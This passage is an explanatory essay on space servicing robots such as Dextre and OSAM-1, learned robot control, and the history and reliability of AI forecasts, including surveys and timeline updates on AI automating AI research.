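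A slow robot can still be useful. When the station needed new batteries in the winter of 2016–17, planners used Dextre to cut the number of spacewalks from around six to two, according to Bergin (2017), in *Dextre praised for aiding ISS battery upgrade*. The robot removed old batteries and installed new ones, while astronauts moved the adapter plates. Dextre's part was planned to take 16 days, a record, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *International Space Station news* (2016). Avoiding about four spacewalks justified the long operation, because spacewalks are risky. *From Past to Future* (Shepherdson and Prosser, 2025) counts 481 spacewalks by all countries up to August 2024. Something went wrong on 20 per cent of them, and an astronaut was injured on 3 per cent.

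Shepherdson and Prosser also give yearly averages for work outside the station:

| Type of work | With Canadarm2 only | After Dextre arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Robot operations without a spacewalk | 47.9 | 108.9 |
| Spacewalks with robot support | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Spacewalks without robot support | 4.6 | 2.5 |

They treat the fall in unsupported spacewalks as proof that robots replaced astronauts. But astronauts would have needed fewer spacewalks anyway once they had finished building the station, and both writers work for MDA Space, which built the robots. The battery job is better evidence, because planners had estimated how many spacewalks the same work would take without Dextre.

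### Who controls it

The station's designers expected astronauts to operate the Canadian robots from inside. *Canada and the International Space Station Program* (Marceau, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on the ground now send the vast majority of the commands, about 360,000 in five years, or nearly 200 a day. Much of the work happens while the crew sleeps. A Canadian official told SpaceQ that Dextre often needs millimetre precision, and an astronaut running on a treadmill shakes the station too much for that.

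Radio delay makes control from the ground slow. When NASA considered sending a robot to repair the Hubble Space Telescope, it expected a delay of about 2.5 seconds, according to the National Research Council's *State of the Art in Robotics* (2005). At full speed, the servicer's arm would have travelled 60 inches (1.5 metres), its own length, in that time. To limit movement during the delay to a millimetre, an operator would have to move the arm at no more than 0.4 millimetres a second.

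Even if the operator slows down, force feedback like the servicer's causes trouble when it arrives late, because the operator reacts to a contact that has already changed and each correction can make the next error larger. The National Research Council warned that a delay of even a fraction of a second could make such a system unstable, and that robots needed force feedback to join and separate connectors. A robot that responds to forces by itself avoids the delay, but someone has to program or train it to do so.

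Engineers have automated some work in orbit by preparing the target for the robot. In the late 1990s a Japanese satellite, ETS-VII, found and captured another satellite autonomously. The target had markings and fittings for the purpose, much like those Lumia proposed for the servicer in 1990. In 2007 an arm on DARPA's Orbital Express mission also captured a satellite autonomously. Neither robot had to work out how to repair an unfamiliar machine.

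### Two arms, jammed bolts and cables

Congress wanted a robot whose two arms could work together. Dextre first used both arms at once in October 2020, twelve years after its launch. One arm guided a hose into a port while the other pushed a snake-like camera into the pipe to check the hose's position. In June 2024 Dextre rearranged three of the station's external cameras, including one from its own body. Marceau and colleagues point out that nobody had designed Dextre for this job. It is therefore more adaptable than a factory robot, although people planned the sequence of steps.

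Mechanical problems can stop both astronauts and robots. Spaceflight101's *ISS Robots successfully Replace critical Power Switching Unit outside Space Station* reports that two astronauts once struggled for hours with jammed bolts while replacing a power switching unit, and had to go out again with makeshift tools to clean away metal filings. Robots later replaced two units of the same type without a spacewalk. The second replacement followed a failure in 2019 that cut the station's power by nearly a quarter, according to I-Connect007's *How Mission Control Used Robotics to Successfully Restore Full Power*. But Spaceflight101's *ISS Robots prepare for Battery Replacements* describes how Dextre's gripper repeatedly stopped short of closing on a tool, which delayed the work. In June 2026 astronauts had to replace a worn wrist joint on Canadarm2.

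The closest recent equivalent to the servicer's assembly work is the installation of six new solar arrays between 2021 and 2023, which took 15 spacewalks. Canadarm2 provided reach and strength by carrying an astronaut who held the rolled-up array. A second astronaut fixed the array to its bracket, and astronauts also connected the cables, so people did the work that required dexterity.

NASA also tried a humanoid robot inside the station. Robonaut 2 arrived in 2011 to test whether a machine with human-like hands could use the crew's tools. Engineers added legs in 2014, but the robot developed an electrical fault, and NASA brought it back to Earth in 2018 without having used it for routine work.

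### OSAM-1

NASA's next attempt at a free-flying repair robot had much in common with the servicer, and Goddard managed both. NASA awarded the first contract in 2016, when the project was called Restore-L, and later renamed it OSAM-1. The robot was to use two arms to grip and refuel Landsat 7, an Earth-observing satellite not designed for refuelling. NASA then added a third arm to assemble an antenna in orbit.

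The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Demonstrate Robotic Servicing of On-Orbit Satellites* (2023) is an audit of the project. In 2017 NASA expected the project to cost $626 million to $753 million and to be ready for launch in 2020. By 2022 the estimate was $2.05 billion, with a launch in December 2026, and the auditors expected further increases. Maxar, the main contractor, was about two years late with both the spacecraft and the third arm. Goddard also had trouble with the electronics that drove the other two arms and with a laser system for measuring distance. NASA attributed about $165 million of the increase to the pandemic.

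OSAM-1's only planned customer did not need it. The US Geological Survey had intended to retire Landsat 7, and two newer satellites were already doing the same work. OSAM-1 would have cost three times as much as Landsat 7, excluding the older satellite's launch. NASA justified the project by arguing that a successful demonstration would help start a new industry, but that depended on companies wanting the technology.

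According to NASA's *On-orbit Servicing, Assembly, and Manufacturing 1 (OSAM-1)*, satellite operators were losing interest in refuelling spacecraft not built for it, which left the OSAM-1 project without a committed partner. NASA decided to cancel the project in February 2024. Congress then provided another $227 million and asked for a reduced mission that could fly in 2026. NASA concluded that this plan was too risky and offered too little in return, and began shutting the project down in October 2024.

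| | Flight Telerobotic Servicer | OSAM-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cost | Up to 25 per cent over its allocated budget | From at most $753 million to $2.05 billion |
| Delay to first flight | At least 22 months | About six years |
| Intended user | The space station, until its redesign | None that had committed |
| Position of Congress | Ordered the robot, then cut its funding | Repeatedly gave more money than NASA requested |
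| Decision to stop | Followed the loss of funding | NASA's own, despite new funding |

Between 2018 and 2021 Congress gave OSAM-1 $764 million, although NASA had asked for only $224 million and had proposed turning it into a ground test. A shortage of money therefore cannot explain its cancellation, though it largely explains the servicer's. OSAM-1 also had more serious engineering problems. But both projects needed the government to pay for a capability before anyone had agreed to use it, and faster computers had not changed that.

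### Robots with paying customers

DARPA made a different arrangement for its present project. It paid the US Naval Research Laboratory to develop a robot for servicing satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles (36,000 kilometres) up. SpaceLogistics, a subsidiary of Northrop Grumman, supplied the spacecraft and will operate it. In return the company may sell the robot's services, according to *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (2026), from the US military news service DVIDS. The government thus paid much of the development cost, which no single customer had been willing to do for the servicer.

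The spacecraft launched on 21 July 2026 with two arms, each with seven joints (Brown, 2026, *The Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on July 21 with two seven-jointed arms*). Its first task is to attach small propulsion units to three ageing communications satellites. ABC News' *Private mission launches to extend life of out-of-gas communication satellites* (2026) names SES of Luxembourg and Optus of Australia as the operators that would benefit. The units should keep each satellite working for several more years and save the operators millions of dollars.

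The robot had paying customers but was still hard to build. *DARPA readies robotic deep-space repair satellite for 2026 launch* (2026) describes nine years of delays since the project's announcement in 2017. Maxar, the original contractor, left in 2019, the pandemic disrupted supplies, and SpaceLogistics had difficulty fitting the robot to its spacecraft. Reaching geosynchronous orbit takes about a year, so the robot has not yet serviced anything.

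The spacecraft will also start with human operators, whom NASA is helping to supply (NASA, 2026). It carries processors for future AI operations (Military Embedded Systems, *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman*, 2026). NASA planned the same move from human operators to AI for the servicer, but computers and software that can recognise objects now exist.

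A cheaper mission failed because its spacecraft had trouble controlling the direction in which it pointed. A robot cannot use its arms, however good their software, if its spacecraft cannot hold still. NASA had agreed to pay Katalyst Space $30 million to raise the orbit of its Swift telescope, which was sinking towards the atmosphere. Katalyst's three-armed spacecraft, LINK, reached orbit in July 2026. *NASA Announces Next Steps for Swift Rescue Mission* (Williams, 2026) reported that by late August NASA had reduced the plan to practising an approach. In September, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) reported that LINK had failed to raise the telescope and was about to fall back to Earth.

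### How a robot learns to pick something up

On Earth, researchers have moved from programming each movement to training robots on examples. The usual method is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For example, Google DeepMind made RT-2 in 2023 by taking a model already trained on pictures and text from the web and training it further on recordings of a robot at work.

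Suppose someone tells the robot to pick up a sponge. The network converts the picture and the instruction into tokens and processes them together. It then outputs a short string of numbers, much as a chatbot generates words. Three numbers set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it turns, one sets the gripper, and one signals whether the task is finished. Ordinary control software turns these numbers into joint movements. The camera then takes another picture and the process repeats, one to three times a second in the largest version of the network.

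Each number has 256 possible values. If a single movement could range from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, the smallest difference between two commands would be about 0.4 millimetres. That is precise enough to handle a sponge, but about 16 times coarser than the smallest movement NASA required of the servicer. Newer models are not limited to fixed steps, and they produce many movements at a time. Some can issue up to 50 movements a second, the minimum rate the servicer's designers set for force reflection.

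Learning from the web helps a robot recognise things that were not in the recordings it was trained on. RT-2, which learned from the web and from robot recordings, succeeded 62 per cent of the time in situations new to the robot, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model trained on the same recordings. RT-2 did not learn new physical skills from the web, such as how to fold a towel, but it could apply movements it already knew to unfamiliar objects, for example by pushing a toy it had never seen.

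In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The robot put away dishes and tidied bedrooms, though it did not always succeed on the first try. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but these made up only about 2 per cent of the examples in the main training phase. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. The result is good evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar room without a programmer mapping it first, which was one of the abilities the servicer lacked. However, mistakes are less serious when tidying a bedroom than in orbit, where a failed grasp could break a connector.

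### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. People grasp a cup without conscious thought, so they find it easy but cannot explain how they do it.

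Knowledge engineering suited robots even less than it suited medicine. Feigenbaum's engineers could get rules from a lung specialist through long questioning, but nobody can state the rules for adjusting a grip as a wet glass starts to slip. Learning from examples avoids this problem, but it needs recordings of the skill. The web has few of these because people did not record their joint angles and fingertip forces during everyday tasks such as cooking.

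Robot companies have to create most of these recordings themselves, usually by having a person steer a robot's arms through a task. Google's team needed 17 months and 13 robots to record the 130,000 demonstrations behind RT-2. By November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, had 270,000 hours of recordings. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read the text on which Meta trained Llama 3, nearly 2,800 times the length of Generalist's recordings.

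The comparison is loose, since an hour of video and joint measurements contains far more raw data than an hour of reading. It also does not mean the shortage is permanent. At $30 an hour for operators, 750 million hours of demonstrations would cost about $22 billion, excluding the robots. Companies invest that much in AI in little more than a week. To spend it on demonstrations, they would need to believe that the recordings would make robots reliable enough to sell. They would also need to collect the recordings with robot hands good enough that the data would still be useful when the next hand came out.

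### Brooks and the humanoid companies

The best-known sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the 1980s he noticed that insects with very little brainpower moved far more capably than his robots. He concluded that researchers were using the wrong method, and he built simple machines that reacted directly to what they sensed. Moravec had blamed much the same failures on a shortage of computing power.

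In September 2025 Brooks published an essay criticizing the companies building general-purpose humanoid robots. He expects investors to lose a great deal of money on them over the next 15 years, according to Deccan Herald. His main technical objection is that nobody has a good way to record, store or transmit the detailed touch information that human fingers collect. He therefore doubts that robots trained mostly on video will ever match human hands.

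Brooks also considers walking robots dangerous and says he would not go within three feet of one. Cutting the power would have stopped the servicer's arm safely, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto someone. A robot on wheels does not have this problem. He expects useful robots to have wheels and several arms, even if people call them humanoid.

Developers have replied to different parts of his case. Some researchers accept that video may not be enough and propose adding touch sensors, or recording measurements from inside the robot while a person operates it. This could work, but nobody yet knows whether it will be cheap enough. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics argues that robots can be valuable well before they match human dexterity. He is probably right, since Dextre is far clumsier than an astronaut and has still spared astronauts spacewalks. But a company that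 promises a robot able to do everything a person can needs much more than that. On safety, 1X Technologies says new mechanisms make its home robot, NEO, gentle around people.

Brooks's own company, Rethink Robotics, made two robots that could work safely beside people. Industry observers say their safety mechanisms made them too imprecise to sell well, but Brooks blames their unfamiliar design. He now has a competing interest as co-founder of a company that makes wheeled warehouse carts.

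The $20,000 price of 1X's robot includes help from employees. When the robot could not manage a task, an employee was to take over by remote control and use the session to teach it. This arrangement supports Brooks's view that such robots were not yet ready to work alone in 2025. It also lets the company collect the missing data while customers pay part of the cost.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest example of robots working among the public. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a car steering itself in 1987, but a commercial service came more than 30 years later. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and that is too much driving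 for luck to explain the difference.

Robots still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

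Driving is easier than repair work in one important way, because a car has to avoid touching things, which it can do by steering, accelerating and braking, while a repair robot has to touch things constantly and with the right force. The success of self-driving cars is therefore strong evidence that computers can now see well enough to act in public, but weak evidence that they can undo a jammed bolt.

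### Computing, hardware, safety and demand

Today's processors would remove most of the servicer's control delay. Recognising objects and planning movements also needed learning methods, training data and far more computing power than NASA could fly in 1991. The results in unfamiliar homes suggest that all three are now good enough for some simple jobs.

Robot hands, touch sensors, bolts and spacecraft thrusters improve much more slowly than processors. A chip company can sell one design to millions of customers, while engineers have to develop and test a space gripper for very few. Brooks told a student starting a robotics company to imagine the finished product as a sheet of graph paper on which his research had coloured in one square. The other squares were reliability, manufacturing and deployment. NASA's engineers had made a similar point about laboratory parts that could not survive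 a launch.

Safety approval may become harder as robots learn more of their behaviour. Engineers could thoroughly test the servicer's simple boundary checks, but nobody can test a network with billions of parameters as thoroughly. A designer could still run a learned model within the servicer's system of separate safety computers, which would stop a dangerous command whether it came from a person or a network. Those checks could prevent a collision, but they would not detect that the robot had chosen the wrong cable.

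Demand for autonomy in orbit has also been modest. The station has only a few robots, and trained controllers can operate them every night. Shepherdson and Prosser expect this to change as commercial robots multiply, because nobody could afford a mission control centre for each one. On Mars, where a signal takes up to 22 minutes to arrive, a robot that waited for instructions after every movement would get little done.

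## What experts and investors expect, and how such expectations fared before

Some AI researchers doubted the boom of the 1980s while it was still growing. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel discussion on whether businesses and the military expected too much of AI. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), lets readers compare the panellists' predictions with what happened.

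### The 1984 panel

McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, the Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, and every AI start-up would fail. Researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. Some people already called this scenario an "AI winter". McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the scenario as a warning that came true about five years later, but omits that McDermott doubted it.

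A milder version did happen. The market for expert systems declined, and when Melanie Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. But Japan's government went on to another large computing project, and several start-ups lasted well beyond 1989. According to Senator, Inference Corporation stayed in business until another company bought it in 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

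Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried most about big companies, many of which were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, the main sponsor of American AI research. Gill's finding that many expert systems fell out of use when their developers left supports Schank's concern about staffing, but it does not show that executives' complaints caused the funding cuts.

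Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, correctly expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, but the government cut it later in the decade. John McDermott, who had built R1, doubted that disappointment would drive sponsors away. He thought people who found mistakes in a useful program would learn its limits. Many companies did keep using expert systems after the Lisp machine market collapsed, so he was partly right about customers but wrong about research funding.

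B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained that people saw a few working systems and assumed that "all it takes is more of the same". His warning was sound for the technology of 1984, since adding rules to systems such as XCON and Cyc gave disappointing results. But training neural networks with more computing power and text has worked much better, so the warning does not apply to every technology.

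### Brooks in 1988 and 2025

In March 1988 Rodney Brooks, now a critic of humanoid robot companies, wrote a column called *AI: great expectations* for a manufacturing magazine (Brooks, 1988). He observed that expert systems were in a bust and that neural networks were the next fashion. Start-ups were writing business plans around networks that had rarely done anything outside simulation. He expected more modest results than the enthusiasts did, and he was right for about two decades.

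Brooks also thought intelligence was a vast collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to work out one by one. Today a single network can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which is strong evidence against his view for work done with words and symbols. His view fits robots better, since their hands and sense of touch still need separate solutions.

When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he revisited two old forecasts he had used as examples of hype. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley had imagined computers working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks accepts that computers now do the first two jobs, but by his figures this takes machines about 100 billion times as fast as those of 1949.

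The other forecast came from Bernard Widrow of Stanford. Brooks had written in 1988 that Widrow expected neural networks to make programming obsolete by 1963. When Brooks reread Widrow's 1962 paper, he found a more modest claim, that people would teach a new kind of computer with examples instead of programming it. Brooks admitted that he had exaggerated the forecast, but he still considers the original unwarranted for its time, because fulfilling it took decades of research and more than a billion times as many adjustable weights as the 1,500 planned for Widrow's next machine.

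Berkeley and Widrow were right about the direction of progress, but neither could have known how long it would take, and skeptics of their forecasts would have seemed right for about half a century.

### Surveys of researchers

Many forecasts today concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI surveyed 475 people, 67 per cent of them from universities and 19 per cent from companies. In the survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53 per cent of the respondents were in North America and that the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning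 models were still new.

AAAI's question was about a method, so the answers do not show when respondents expected AGI. Someone who expected a better method to appear the following year should also have answered "unlikely". In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both method and timing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 per cent must therefore have held both views. But even a random sample this small would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

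The research group AI Impacts runs a larger series of surveys. It asks researchers for the year by which they see a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answers:

| Survey | Median year for a 50 per cent chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
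| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The dates have not always moved in one direction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey from the early 2010s, gives a median of 2040, earlier than any in the table. That survey polled different groups, including members of an AGI conference, so the later dates may be due more to the change in sample than to experts changing their minds. Its mean was 2081, because a few respondents gave very distant years.

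For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed those from people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. The answers date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026, so they predate almost two years of rapid progress.

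The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than sampling does. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Respondents may have been thinking of laws, customs and public resistance, although the question was about what would be possible. Such forecasts are a poor basis for planning because a change in wording can move them by half a century.

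*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it has never happened. But researchers can score experts' predictions of nearer events. In a 2025 survey cited in the same review, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026.

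*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Benjamin Todd had himself argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result supports his view, though he also scored his own forecasts as too cautious. The exercise covered only a short period during a boom, which favours optimists, and a similar one in the 1960s would have favoured pessimists.

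### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes much more specific predictions and revises them often. It became known for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. The table combines its later updates with Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a report on an earlier revision:

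| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that programs entirely by itself | 2027 as the likeliest year |
| Around the end of 2025 | The same | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 |

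The April and August dates come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the group. Three months before April, his date for replacing programmers had been late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August.

The November forecast relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution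 at 1.2 to 2.4 times.

Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that progress had been surprisingly fast, rather than that METR's estimate was too high, and adjusted their forecasts.

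The writer Ramez Naam disputes this kind of forecast in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Naam compares such estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. At Google, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

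Success rates at OpenAI are nevertheless rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing software that runs finished models. Even so, these figures support Naam's view that people still do essential parts of the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project was right to bring its dates forward, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than half. That is reasonable, because the group's own date moved by several years in both directions within 20 months.

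### The case that the cycle is repeating

Mitchell attributes the repeated booms and busts partly to four mistaken assumptions about intelligence:

1. People treat success at one task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.
2. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, contrary to Moravec's paradox.
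3. They give programs and tests names that exaggerate what these do. In 1976 Drew McDermott advised a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Similarly, a program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting patterns in the questions, without being able to read well in general.
4. They assume that intelligence can be separated from the body.

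The third point is still persuasive, because models with nearly equal benchmark results performed very differently on Epoch AI's own work. The first is less convincing than it was in 2021, because the most capable systems are no longer built for a single task. The fourth may still apply to robots, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that some of the hardest intellectual work does not require a body. Mitchell named self-driving cars, conversational companions and housekeeping robots as technologies that had proved harder than expected. Of these, only housekeeping robots are still far from routine use.

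Historians offer another explanation that does not depend on what intelligence is. Garvey argues that researchers won funding by making promises and, when those lost credibility, by warning that a rival country would succeed first. He quotes Moravec, who recalled that in the early 1970s researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. ARPA eventually cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. In the 1980s, the American response to Japan's programme helped justify a larger European one. Writing in 2018, Garvey saw a similar race beginning between the United States and China.

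His account explains why sponsors overspend and then lose patience, and better technology does not prevent that. But the account is less useful for predicting whether a technology will work. ARPA's officials had to judge proposals for machines that did not exist, whereas a company can test a current AI model on its own work before paying for more.

### The case that this boom is different

The best reason to expect a different outcome is that one general method keeps improving at many tasks as developers add computing power, data and better training. Builders of expert systems had to collect new knowledge for each subject. Senator reports that selling "empty" expert-system software, which customers had to fill with their own rules, never became a viable business. A language model already contains a great deal of knowledge when a customer first uses it.

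Another difference is that AI is now widely used. Senator reports that 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function by 2025, but he also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Both can be true, because a firm may use a chatbot every day and still fail to automate a department. Models have improved a great deal since then, but managers still have to reorganise work around them, as the owners of expert systems did.

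Research has also become heavily concentrated on one technology. Going by titles, Senator counted one paper on large language models at AAAI's 2022 conference and 264 at its 2025 conference. If progress with these models stalled, much of the field would have to change direction at once.

Senator expects a boom to end in one of three ways. Buyers may become disillusioned, as they did with expert systems. Expectations may sink gradually to a realistic level. Or the technology may transform the world as promised, which the internet eventually did after the excesses of the late 1990s. He thought a gradual decline in expectations was the most likely outcome for language models, but he was writing before most of the advances of 2026, which make a transformation more plausible than it was then.

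### The money then and now

| | 1980s | Present boom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024, nearly $1 trillion now |
| Main source of research money | Governments, especially DARPA | Companies and their investors |
| Typical customers | Large firms building systems for their own use | Organisations of most kinds, and individuals |
| Makers of AI hardware | Small specialists such as Symbolics, along with Texas Instruments and Xerox | Nvidia and other very large companies |
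| Buyers of AI hardware | Mainly research laboratories | Mainly large cloud and AI companies |

American prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so present investment is about 300 times as large in real terms. The comparison is approximate because the estimates may cover different kinds of spending.

Government programmes of the 1980s were also small by present standards. Garvey lists $1.5 billion over five years for Europe's ESPRIT, and $500 million each for Britain's Alvey and the Fifth Generation project (a little more than Ishikawa's figure for the latter). With the Strategic Computing Initiative's $1 billion, these total $3.5 billion, or about $10 billion at today's prices. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190*.

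At that rate Anthropic would earn about $67 billion a year, roughly a fifteenth of the industry's yearly investment. Data centres last for several years, so revenue does not have to cover their cost at once, but investors are clearly counting on much more growth. Some of the money is borrowed, and companies must repay it even if sales grow more slowly than they hoped. *AI #192*, also by Mowshowitz, reports a $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic to obtain TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

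Because of private money, no single agency could now cut off most of AI's funding, as ARPA nearly could in the 1970s. But private investors can leave faster than governments. Ohlander observed in 1984 that government programmes are hard to start but usually continue for some time once started. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, have traded publicly since November 2026 (*AI #195*), so its investors can sell on any trading day.

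### Falling investment and technical progress

People often use "AI winter" for both a fall in investment and a halt in technical progress, but investment can fall while technical progress continues. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, compared published diagrams of AI's history and found that they generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Such diagrams mostly record enthusiasm and funding rather than what programs could do.

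IBM kept funding its chess computer Deep Blue during the AI winter, so its engineers could keep improving it despite the field's poor reputation. In 1996 Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov 4–2, which Garvey calls AI's lowest point, but it won the rematch a year later.

Share price movements over a few days are an even worse guide to technical progress. Mowshowitz notes that the stock market fell sharply in November 2026, around the time of the Riemann proof. A lasting fall in investment would be more serious now than in the 1990s, because the largest training runs cost far more than a chess computer. Developers would have to postpone some runs, but they could still use their existing models and look for cheaper ways to train new ones.
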